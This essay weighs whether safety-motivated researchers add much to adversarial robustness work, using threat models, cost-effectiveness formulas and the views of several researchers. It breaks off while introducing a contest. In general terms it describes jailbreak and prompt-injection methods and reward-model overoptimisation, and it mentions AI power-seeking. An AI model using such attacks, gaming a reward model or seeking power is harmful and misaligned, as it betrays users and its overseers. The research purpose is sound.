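# Do safety-motivated researchers add much to adversarial robustness research?

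## Adversarial robustness and how the value of one more researcher is reckoned

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. The term also names the field that studies this. Much of the early work concerned image recognition, where a very small change to a picture can make a neural network give the wrong answer, but the field now also covers language models and the agents built from them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists cases in which altered images caused self-driving cars to swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs.

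Safety-motivated researchers, who choose topics by how much the work would reduce large-scale harm from AI, disagree about whether to work on adversarial robustness. The field already has many researchers, which suggests that one more would add little, but they may be studying the wrong attacks. Judging between these views requires a way to specify exactly which attacks a piece of research addresses and a way to estimate how much one more researcher adds to a field of a given size.

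### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or built to make a model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. The photograph looks the same to a person, but a classifier that labeled the original correctly now labels it incorrectly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the usual notation, in which $C(x)$ is the label that the classifier assigns to an input $x$, and $y$ is the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds if it finds an altered input $x^{adv}$ that gets any wrong label, so that $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, $y^*$, which is harder because every targeted success is also an untargeted one but not the reverse.

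Whether a model counts as robust depends on what the attacker may do. A threat model specifies this as a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because a scientific claim has to be falsifiable. If someone says only that a classifier is robust, no experiment can contradict the claim, because nobody has said what the attacker may do. The claim would be trivially false if the attacker were allowed to swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog.

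Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker sees the whole model and its defences, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and there are intermediate and more restricted cases. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), the white-box assumption is the most common in the literature because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. A defence that depends on secrecy gives little protection once its details leak.

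Most of the classic work assumes that the attacker can make only norm-bounded perturbations. A computer represents an image as a long list of numbers, and a perturbation $\delta$ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. A norm measures the size of such a list as a single number, and the attacker may use any perturbation whose size is within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$. Under the popular $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any one entry. With $\varepsilon$ set to 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8.

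Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this assumption into a training objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \, W(\theta, x, y), \qquad \text{where} \quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

In this formula, $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on the altered input $x+\delta$ when the right answer is $y$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, for instance all those with $\ell_\infty$ size at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum, $W$, is the worst loss an attacker can cause on this one input with an allowed perturbation. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst case over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum represents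 the developer's task of finding the parameters that make this average as small as possible. Ordinary training minimises the same expression without the inner maximum.

Solving the inner problem in the formula means attacking a model, and solving the outer one means adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks on the current model and trains on them. A quick attack takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A stronger one, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and after each one pulls the input back inside the allowed set. This method was not guaranteed to get near the true worst case, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested it by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The peaks were far apart, but their losses were almost all similar, with no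 extreme outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better.

A complete solution to the problem would guarantee that no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model. The guarantee would not cover perturbations outside $\mathcal{S}$, and real attackers have little reason to avoid those. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that a malicious program only has to get past the detector and need not look almost identical to a harmless program. Someone trying to get a copyrighted image past a filter can rotate it, which is a large change by any of the usual norms. The paper accepts that simplified problems help research but urges the field not to concentrate too heavily on any one of them.

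### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and reward models

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a language model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In image attacks the attacker wants the model to be wrong, but a jailbreaker usually wants it to be competent, because bad instructions for a weapon are useless. The jailbreaker can also write anything, since there is no original input to stay close to. Vassilev and colleagues catalogue attacks that assign the model a role to play, encode the request or translate it into a less common language, or work towards the forbidden subject over several harmless-looking turns. Some attacks are more like the older image attacks, and use gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing.

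From here on, "prompt injection" means instructions that turn an AI agent against its user and are hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly. The attacker may want the agent to pass on private data, misreport what it has read or stop working. They cannot change the user's request or the developer's instructions, but they can put whatever they like in the document they control.

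A reward model is trained to predict human approval, and developers use the scores it gives another model's answers to train that model. It fails when it gives a high score to an answer that people would judge to be poor. Often no person is attacking it, but training shifts the second model towards whatever raises the score, which amounts to a very long search for answers that the reward model overrates. The search may change the whole answer, and nothing limits the size of the change unless the developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Researchers call it reward overoptimisation when the search goes on long enough for the score to rise while true quality falls.

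The min-max formula still fits all of these in outline, if $\mathcal{S}$ becomes the set of all possible prompts, web pages or answers, and a judgement of how much harm results replaces the loss. But these sets aren't small and well defined, as the set for images was, so the inner problem is harder to solve and to score. A program can compare two image labels, but somebody has to decide whether a reply to a jailbreak really amounts to harmful help. It is therefore unclear how much of the work on images carries over to the newer problems, and much of the dispute about extra researchers depends on the answer.

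### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The method that most safety-motivated researchers use to value an extra person comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the movement's main discussion site, traces the method to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who developed it around 2013, when GiveWell was looking for new causes to fund. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, a blog post of May 2014, Karnofsky judged how promising a cause is by three qualities. Importance is how much good a victory would do, tractability is how likely a victory looks, and crowdedness is how much of the existing effort pushes the same way. Karnofsky thought that these could be assessed only "at fairly low resolution" and that they depended on one another. For example,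 gaps in the existing effort are a reason to hope that a newcomer could change something.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the scheme quantitative in late 2014, with neglectedness in place of crowdedness. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted that version. Each factor is a ratio:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra person}}}_{\text{neglectedness}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}}$$

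The percentages cancel, leaving the marginal value, which is the good that one more person does given everyone already at work. The last factor is the percentage increase from adding one person, which is 2% for a team of 50 and 0.02% for a team of 5,000.

*Against neglectedness*, a post on the same forum, objects that the equation is true whatever numbers one puts in the middle, because the terms cancel. It also objects that the equation breaks down for a problem nobody works on, where the first person is an infinite percentage increase. Both points are correct as algebra. Because the equation is an identity, it can't show by itself that small fields are better. That conclusion also needs the empirical claim that a given percentage increase in effort solves about the same share of the problem in a small field as in a large one.

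### Logarithmic returns

The further claim comes from *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), which starts with a single problem of unknown difficulty, such as nuclear fusion. Suppose people have already invested $z$ in it. If the difficulty could plausibly lie anywhere over several orders of magnitude, the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem is about $k/z$, where $k$ is a constant. If a solution brings a benefit $B$, the extra unit is worth $kB/z$. Here $B$ corresponds to importance, $1/z$ to neglectedness and $k$ to tractability, although Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce these three factors.

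The derivation also gives a formula for tractability, $k = p/\ln(y/z)$, where $p$ is the probability of success by the time total investment reaches $y$. Because of the logarithm, $k$ changes little even when $y/z$ changes a lot. If two problems have the same $p$, but one might take 100 times the work done so far and the other 10,000 times, the logarithms are 4.6 and 9.2, so the second problem is half as tractable. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed annual spending of \$5 billion, an annual benefit of \$1,000 billion and an even chance of success within 100 times present resources, and estimated about \$22 of benefit for each dollar spent. Tractability can be much lower if a problem is impossible, in which case $p$ is close to zero, or so far out of reach that work done now has almost no chance of solving it.

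A research field contains many problems. For this case Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed that total value grows with the logarithm of the resources invested. With $N$ people at work, the value is

$$V = k \ln N, \qquad \text{so one more person adds } k\ln(N+1) - k\ln N \approx \frac{k}{N}.$$

Every doubling of the field is then worth the same, so going from 50 people to 100 does as much good as going from 5,000 to 10,000.

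The logarithmic rule rests on the idea that problems in a field differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose roughly equal numbers of problems take ten, a hundred and a thousand days, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. People solve the easy ones first, so each new band of difficulty takes ten times as much work as the last and brings the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt tested the rule in small spreadsheet models where people worked on all the problems in parallel. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.4, where the rule predicts 2. With 200 such problems, the factor was 1.9. The rule is least accurate near the beginning and end of a field, and it fails where one discovery is far more valuable than all the others. Cotton-Barratt also cited drug approvals, industrial experience curves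 and the historical record of research as evidence.

Other curves are possible, and any "100 times" figure depends heavily on which one is assumed. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, the large funder that grew out of Karnofsky's project, treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but has used a curve with more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell's charities. On that curve, marginal value is proportional to $1/N^{0.375}$ instead of $1/N$, so one more person in a field 100 times as large would add about a sixth as much value, instead of a hundredth. GiveWell's grants mostly fund the delivery of known health programmes, so this curve is a poor guide to research.

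The word "resources" is also used loosely. Cotton-Barratt's $z$ is all the effort ever invested, while people who apply the rule usually count current staff. The two measures are proportional if the fields being compared have grown at the same steady rate. A young field that has grown quickly has less accumulated work than its headcount suggests, so counting current staff understates how neglected it is.

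### When work on one problem helps with another

In a hypothetical example, a large field has 5,000 people, and a separate problem of equal importance and tractability has 50. Under the logarithmic rule, one more person adds $k/5{,}000$ to the first and $k/50$ to the second, so a newcomer does 100 times as much good on the problem with 50 people.

That assumes the 5,000 contribute nothing to the small problem. Usually some of their work will transfer to it. If 1% does, the small problem effectively has 50 more people working on it, 100 in all, and the advantage halves. If 20% does, it effectively has 1,050.

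| Share of the large field's work that transfers | Effective number on the small problem | Value of one more person there, relative to the large field |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 |
| 5% | 300 | about 17 |
| 20% | 1,050 | about 5 |

The first few percent of transfer account for most of the drop in the value of a newcomer to the small problem. Two people who put transfer at 0% and 5% would both call it small, but their estimates of that value would differ sixfold. The table also slightly overstates the advantage of working on the small problem, because if work transfers, a newcomer to the large field helps with the small problem too. Counting that help lowers the ratio from 50 to about 33 at 1% transfer, and from about 5 to about 2.4 at 20%.

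80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* discusses the same issue as "indirect effort", using ageing as its example. Very little money goes to research aimed directly at the causes of ageing, but most progress on ageing has probably come from the vast field of biomedical research. 80,000 Hours therefore counts only the direct effort and then gives the problem a lower solvability score, since others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. It also warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look better than a broad one, and that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Both warnings apply to robustness, since "adversarial robustness" is a crowded field and "the robustness of reward models to long training runs" is a much less crowded one. The less the rest of the field contributes to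 the narrower problem, the stronger the case for counting its researchers separately.

### Displacement

The $k/N$ rule assumes that a newcomer raises the number of people at work by one. This fails when there is displacement, meaning that the newcomer does what someone else would have done anyway. 80,000 Hours used to explain this with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. The surgeon seems to have saved 100 lives, but if they had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and performed most of the same operations.

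80,000 Hours later decided that it had made too much of the replaceability argument. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) concedes that a person's true effect is smaller than the visible one, but says that nobody knows how much smaller. Even half of a large visible effect would still be large. Employers often find no suitable second candidate, and when they do, the person they hire is, as far as they can tell, the better of the two. The candidate who loses out does something else, which may also be useful.

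A student who takes a funded place in a popular laboratory may displace another applicant, while one who arrives with their own grant may displace nobody. Separately, if two groups are close to the same result, an extra researcher only brings it forward by some months. Cotton-Barratt's model of a field with many funders counts the benefit this way: the solution arrives sooner, and some of the money that would have paid for it is freed for other uses. The model assumes that newcomers do not change what everyone else puts in. Cotton-Barratt notes that this assumption could fail in either direction, since early work may draw others to a problem and later work may lead them to think it has enough people.

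Displacement is likely to be heavier in a crowded field, where many people are looking at the same open questions. Suppose that four-fifths of a newcomer's work in the large field would have appeared anyway, compared with one-fifth on the small problem. The newcomer's advantage on the small problem then quadruples. At 20% transfer, it rises from about 5 to about 19, still far below the 100 with no transfer.

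### Whether few people means little promise

The main objection to the framework is that a field may be small for a good reason. If everyone who chose research topics had the same aims and was well informed, they would move to topics where the next person added more until nobody could gain by moving. Any topic still empty at that point would not be worth starting. In the formula, low $N$ would go together with low $k$, and a problem with a hundredth of the people and a hundredth of the tractability offers a newcomer no advantage. Even if the problem looks just as tractable as the crowded one, the people who stayed away may know something that the newcomer does not.

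80,000 Hours accepts part of this. Its framework treats neglectedness as a good sign only where others have neglected the problem for bad reasons. The bad reason it stresses most is that they do not value the result. The objection holds only if everyone shares the same aims, and they plainly do not. Philanthropists and governments leave large gaps even in medicine, where the aims are fairly uncontroversial. *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives roughly 100 times the research money. Coefficient Giving has nonetheless moved away from treating neglect as a requirement. It now puts more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and it will enter a crowded area if it finds a specific gap there.

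The reply works when someone can explain why so few people work on the problem. Academic reviewers may reward results on established benchmarks, and companies may pay for defences against the attacks that cost them money. A threat that falls outside both would attract few researchers, even if work on it were promising. But if capable researchers tried the problem and left because nothing worked, the low headcount is evidence about $k$ and a warning to newcomers.

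## The view that safety-motivated researchers add little

The argument against sending another safety-motivated researcher into adversarial robustness draws on crowding, transfer and displacement together. Different people have stressed different parts of it. In full it has five premises:

1. Very many people already work on adversarial robustness.
2. Returns diminish, so each extra researcher adds less than the one before.
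3. What the field learns carries over to the failures that could contribute to a catastrophe.
4. Companies and governments would pay for the work anyway.
5. The same person could work on an emptier problem instead.

On this view, a safety-motivated researcher should choose the problem that fewer people work on. Robustness may still be important, and some people who accept most of the premises give it the highest rating for importance.

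There are two arguments for this view. The crowding argument is that if the field is large, has diminishing returns, and produces results that carry over to the problems that matter, then those problems already have many people working on them in effect. The displacement argument is that if companies would soon pay for the same work, a newcomer adds little even to a problem nobody has touched. Showing that research on images does nothing for jailbreaks answers the crowding argument but not the displacement argument, because a company whose model has a jailbreak problem may still hire people to fix it.

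### What follows if a premise fails

It is hard to dispute that the field is large. Adam Gleave of FAR AI, a safety research organisation, put the number of papers on adversarial examples at 10,000 in a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*. But one part of the field, such as the robustness of reward models, can still be small, and the argument then depends on how much of the other work transfers to it.

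Returns might not diminish on what *Against neglectedness* calls "clustered value problems", where most of the benefit comes only when someone solves the whole problem. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives cryptography as a precedent. For decades codebreakers defeated one cipher after another. The American encryption standard of 1975 fell in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense scrutiny and still appears secure. If robustness research followed the same course, the researchers who joined late might matter most. But Cotton-Barratt derived diminishing returns for this kind of problem too, on the assumption that nobody knows how hard it is. To expect returns not to diminish, one also needs some reason to think that a solution is close.

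Returns can also be low for reasons other than crowding. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* attributes them to a decade of badly chosen research objectives. Researchers optimised target metrics without rigorous standard evaluations, and later tests broke most of the defences that had seemed to work. If that is right, newcomers will add little by repeating these habits but might add a lot with better ones. The view's premises also become harder to accept together, because a field that has made little measurable progress has few results to pass on, which weakens the claim that its work already covers the cases that matter.

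If knowledge from work on images doesn't transfer to jailbreaks or reward models, the number of people working on images doesn't affect how much a newcomer can add to those problems. Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in a post that rates open problems in AI safety, list as a criticism of robustness research that little knowledge seemed to pass between work on images and work on text. They also give a reason to study images anyway, which is that gradients make attacks on images extremely strong, so researchers can practise defending against a powerful optimiser. Attackers have since learned to use gradients on text, so at least that technique has carried over. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) argues that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so defences may carry over less well.

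Outside funding makes a newcomer's work redundant only if it reaches the same problem in time. FAR AI expects that once much of the world economy depends on exploitable AI systems, spending on robustness could match all of today's spending on information security, or even a nation's defence budget. AI systems might also do part of the research. One person's work today would be tiny by comparison, but it could still matter if part of the problem must be solved before that spending arrives. FAR AI thinks part of it must, because developers will use exploitable models to train and check the first very powerful ones.

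Companies now have a motive to pay for robustness. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) reports that, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it over an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes two years of testing, with most of the leading AI companies, for universal jailbreaks, which reliably get harmful help over many exchanges. Davies attributes better resistance to investment, since general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models. This suggests that robustness doesn't come automatically with capability, and that at least some companies are paying for it. Their spending has not yet been enough, since one of the AI Frontiers writers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.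 Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* also says companies may not put its proposed safeguards in place by default. If they don't, a newcomer displaces nobody, and the case that safety-motivated researchers add little rests only on the field being crowded.

The premise about emptier problems depends partly on the person, because someone trained in robustness may be much less productive elsewhere. In the earlier example, a newcomer did 100 times as much good on the smaller problem with no transfer, and about 5 times as much with 20% transfer. Someone only a fifth as productive on the smaller problem would still do more good by moving in the first case, but would do about as much good either way in the second. If there is no good alternative, even a small contribution to a crowded field is worth making.

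### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch gives the most negative verdict in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He gave ten established research areas a score out of 10 for how much they help prevent AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and formed them with almost no deference to other researchers. Five of the ten areas appear here.

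| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Out-of-distribution robustness concerns how systems handle conditions different from those they were trained or tested in. It includes adversarial robustness, which Critch did not score separately. A delivery robot, for example, has to cope with its first snowfall as well as with someone who puts misleading stickers on its route. Critch thought "myopic commercial incentives" would keep the wider area from ever being neglected, because technology companies cannot roll out products that stop working when conditions change.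 That reasoning is strong for ordinary changes such as snowfall but weaker for attacks that are rare and mostly harm people other than the company's customers, so the low scores are weaker evidence about adversarial robustness than about the category as a whole.

Critch scored preference learning, which includes training reward models, no higher for helpfulness. The robustness of reward models falls under both of the areas that Critch scored lowest, so someone who shared Critch's view of both would probably not make an exception for it.

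Critch's neglect scores compare the technical progress made so far in an area with the progress needed, rather than measuring how few people work on it. Critch said explicitly that they did not measure "buzz". A field with thousands of papers and no working solution could therefore be badly neglected by this measure but hardly neglected by headcount. Using the 3/10 score in the formula $k/N$ as though it counted researchers would be a misreading. The forecast of 1/10 for 2030 is likewise a prediction that most of the needed progress will have happened by then.

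Critch had two reasons for the low helpfulness score. First, people in the area rarely think hard about society and human values, which in Critch's view leaves the field "collectively blind" to the effects of what it helps build. Second, progress would mostly help companies deploy more AI sooner. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the second reason in the comments on the Alignment Forum. It seemed to assume that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, so that research changes the release date but not the reliability of the released system. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for instance by releasing a system when the sum of its reliability and speed is high enough.

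An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that reliability and speed both start at 0 and rise by one point a year, and that robustness research adds two points to reliability. If the company waits for a reliability of 5, the research moves the release from year 5 to year 3 and the product is no more reliable. If the company waits for reliability and speed to total 10, the release moves only from year 5 to year 4, and the product has a speed of 4 and a reliability of 6 instead of 5 for each, so it keeps half of the added reliability.

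Critch accepted the description and defended the assumption. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in decisions about real products that it is roughly correct to treat it as the only factor, and that progress "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time". Critch still recommended studying the subject for its educational value.

Neither of them offered data on how companies decide. Even on Critch's model, though, someone has to set the required level, and that level can change. Critch's theory is that technical research helps most by showing that companies can meet a demand, which makes it easier for governments to impose it. Rohin Shah, then the writer of a newsletter on alignment research, used this theory to argue against the low score. Shah expected most demands to require that an AI system have some property, such as never deceiving people into thinking it is human.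 Meeting such a demand takes one kind of research to train the system to have the property, and robustness research to make the property hold in every situation. If regulators then require this, the research has made the systems that companies release more reliable. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 suggests that governments are now willing to set a required level themselves, at least for cyberattacks.

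Christiano and Shah also disagreed with Critch about where the danger lies. Christiano thought that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if they had seen it in training. Out-of-distribution robustness is mainly about making good behaviour persist after training, so on that view the area deserves far more than 1/10. Shah agreed that commercial incentives are strong, but still put the risk of an existential failure at about 10% if nobody concerned with the long-term future intervened. That figure was for AI systems that do not try to do what people want, which is a different problem from robustness, but the same reasoning applies to robustness because strong incentives can solve most of a problem and still leave enough to justify a career working on it.

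### Ratings that separate importance from neglect

Hendrycks and Woodside rated each research area on importance, neglectedness and tractability, giving one to three dots for each factor. Their post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
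| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden "Trojan" behaviour | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Power-averseness means training models to avoid gaining more power than they need. It has the same importance and tractability ratings as adversarial robustness but is more neglected, with "a handful of people" working on it compared with "numerous researchers" on adversarial robustness. By these ratings, a newcomer with no special skills should choose power-averseness. The ratings don't show how much better that choice is, because three dots need not mean three times as neglected as one.

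So few people work on power-averseness plausibly because there is little reason to fund it. As Hendrycks and Woodside point out, a model that avoids power would be worth less to companies and much less to armies. In 80,000 Hours' sense, this is a bad reason for neglect, which is a good sign for a newcomer. However, the post also includes the criticism that a capable model's drive for power is impossible to counteract. If so, the area is neglected because it is hopeless. The post's two-dot rating for tractability rests mainly on easy early problems that nobody had yet tried.

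Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness three dots for importance because they think a safe superintelligence would need to be very reliable. In particular, a model that stands in for human values must stay reliable when another AI system optimises hard against it. They gave the area only one dot for neglectedness, but kept it on their list and said parts of it were neglected. Robustness also rated better than transparency, the study of what goes on inside a model, which already has a large research community. So the ratings are a reason to prefer power-averseness or honesty to robustness, but not to prefer transparency.

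They also considered whether progress would make AI more capable in general, which is close to Critch's worry about deployment. They found that nearly all methods for images don't affect general capability, and that adversarial training makes a classifier much less accurate on ordinary pictures. This only partly answers Critch, because a method that adds nothing to a model's abilities can still speed up its release if the company was delaying it for fear of attacks.

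FAR AI came to a similar view of robustness in 2023. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that the problem is serious because many plans for aligning AI would fail if one model could exploit another's weaknesses. But it rates robustness low in neglectedness, because machine-learning researchers have given it so much attention, and low to medium in tractability, because progress has been modest. FAR AI knew of few neglected and tractable directions that might solve the problem before AI transforms the economy. It hoped that existing work on defences would continue, but advised people to be selective about joining it. It was more enthusiastic about fault-tolerant alignment, meaning safety methods designed to work even if the models they rely on can be exploited.

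Of these three verdicts, only Critch's makes robustness research look nearly worthless to someone worried about extinction, and it applies to the wider category. FAR AI and Hendrycks and Woodside accept that the field is crowded but treat the problem as important. Critch's objection depends on what companies do with progress, so it would still apply if someone found a neglected part of the field. That discovery would weaken the other two verdicts, which rest mostly on how many people already work in the field.

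### The narrower complaint about jailbreak papers

Full statements of this argument from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The closest is a narrower argument from inside the field, Javier Rando's *Do not write jailbreak papers* (2025), published in the blog section of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It advises researchers not to work on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. Rando objects to papers that raise the success rate of a known kind of attack by a few percentage points, for example by putting the forbidden request into another fictional setting.

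According to the post, GCG, an early gradient-based jailbreak, remains a standard tool for evaluating robustness, and researchers have not replaced it with its slightly stronger successors. This is direct evidence of diminishing returns, because the papers that introduced those successors probably added little if other researchers don't use them.

According to Rando, some colleagues replied that even incremental papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but preferred problems where the work would have a "larger counterfactual impact". Others said that AI systems are getting harder to break. Rando accepted this, but attributed most of the improvement to closed systems with many components and said that worst-case robustness remained unsolved. Rando's position is the argument from crowding applied to one kind of paper. Rando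 still wants researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability and to test defences that seem strong, so the advice is to change topic within the field.

### The moderate form

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on misuse, took a position between these views when discussing a December 2023 post by Aidan O'Gara, *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*. O'Gara argues that more people should work on robustness, since malicious users might otherwise get help from AI with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Greenblatt doubted that robustness work was the best choice for many people who want to do good, because large-scale hacking or persuasion would take so many requests to a model that society would probably notice and restrict access before the damage became extreme. Greenblatt also thought that misuse could badly hurt AI companies commercially, so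 they would probably benefit from investing heavily in preventing it.

O'Gara answered that the post was meant to show that robustness counts as useful safety research, and that he had deliberately avoided calling it the best option for any particular person. He expected the safety field to grow to 10,000 people later in the decade and feared that its few favourite topics would not have room for them all. A field of that size might still include a topic that a group of a dozen should skip. Even so, O'Gara thought robustness should make up no more than 5 or 10% of the research that safety-focused researchers were then producing. Greenblatt agreed with "basically all of this".

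Under the logarithmic rule, one more person is worth $k/N$, so the best arrangement spreads people across areas in proportion to $k$, counting outsiders whose work helps. Suppose that 15 of 300 safety researchers, or 5%, work on robustness, and that outsiders help with none of the group's other problems. If outsiders don't help with robustness either, 15 is the right number when robustness accounts for 5% of the total $k$. If they contribute the equivalent of 50 people, 65 people out of 350 are working on robustness, and it has to account for about 19%. If the work of 5,000 outsiders carries over in full, the figure is about 95%. Under this rule, anyone who wants even 5% of safety researchers to work on robustness must either think it matters far more than all their other problems combined, or believe that most of the existing field's work does not help with the cases they care about.

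## The view that they work on threats the rest of the field neglects

People who think safety-motivated researchers add a lot to adversarial robustness can agree that an extra researcher adds less in a crowded field. But they can argue that few people work on the specific problems these researchers study, because a crowded field can still contain neglected problems. To support this view, they need evidence that existing work misses important attacks and that safety-motivated researchers study those attacks.

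### Small perturbations and real attackers

Some of the best evidence that the field had chosen the wrong attacks comes from a paper within it, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Of the papers it examined, which proposed defences against small perturbations and justified them on security grounds, well over fifty used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker makes a norm-bounded change to an input drawn at random from the data. To find out who would attack a real system under such rules, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a plausible example of each kind.

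| What the attacker may submit | Plausible case |
|---|---|
| A change that no person could notice | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks ordinary | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a payload | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

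People who stream a pirated boxing match don't need their changes to the video to be invisible, because their viewers will put up with odd cropping or a large border. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash can knock over a stop sign or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, instead of altering it subtly as in the defence papers' usual example. The cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

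Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best defence, by Mądry and colleagues, had survived many attacks that stayed within its norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by any amount, so that a person could still read the digit. The defence failed on every image. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the model and succeeded after a median of six tries.

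Mądry and colleagues had not claimed protection against large changes, so the experiment does not refute their result. It does show that a strong defence under one threat model can be useless under a similar one. Techniques may transfer better than finished defences. Adversarial training can use any attack that supplies examples, and safety-motivated researchers later ran it with attacks quite unlike those Mądry and colleagues used.

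One practical reason so many researchers kept to small perturbations is that a program can score these attacks by itself, since a small enough change cannot alter the true label. If the attacker may submit any image, a person has to look at each one. Ian Goodfellow, who was on Gilmer's team, had earlier helped to introduce the norm limit as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would generalise. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions ended up optimising the metric directly and did not seem to generalise. The difficulty of scoring other attacks is no sign that they are unimportant, which helps the case for working on them. But it also means that each result takes more work to obtain, which lowers tractability.

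The critique exempted older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had long assumed realistic attackers. Security researchers were therefore already studying some of the threats that machine-learning researchers neglected. Goodfellow also partly dissented in a note, saying that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research if it reveals something fundamental about neural networks.

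### A contest with no limit on the attacker

Two months later, a group that overlapped with Gilmer's tried to give researchers a better problem to work on. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* lists five organisers from Google, including Goodfellow, and one from OpenAI, Paul Christiano.

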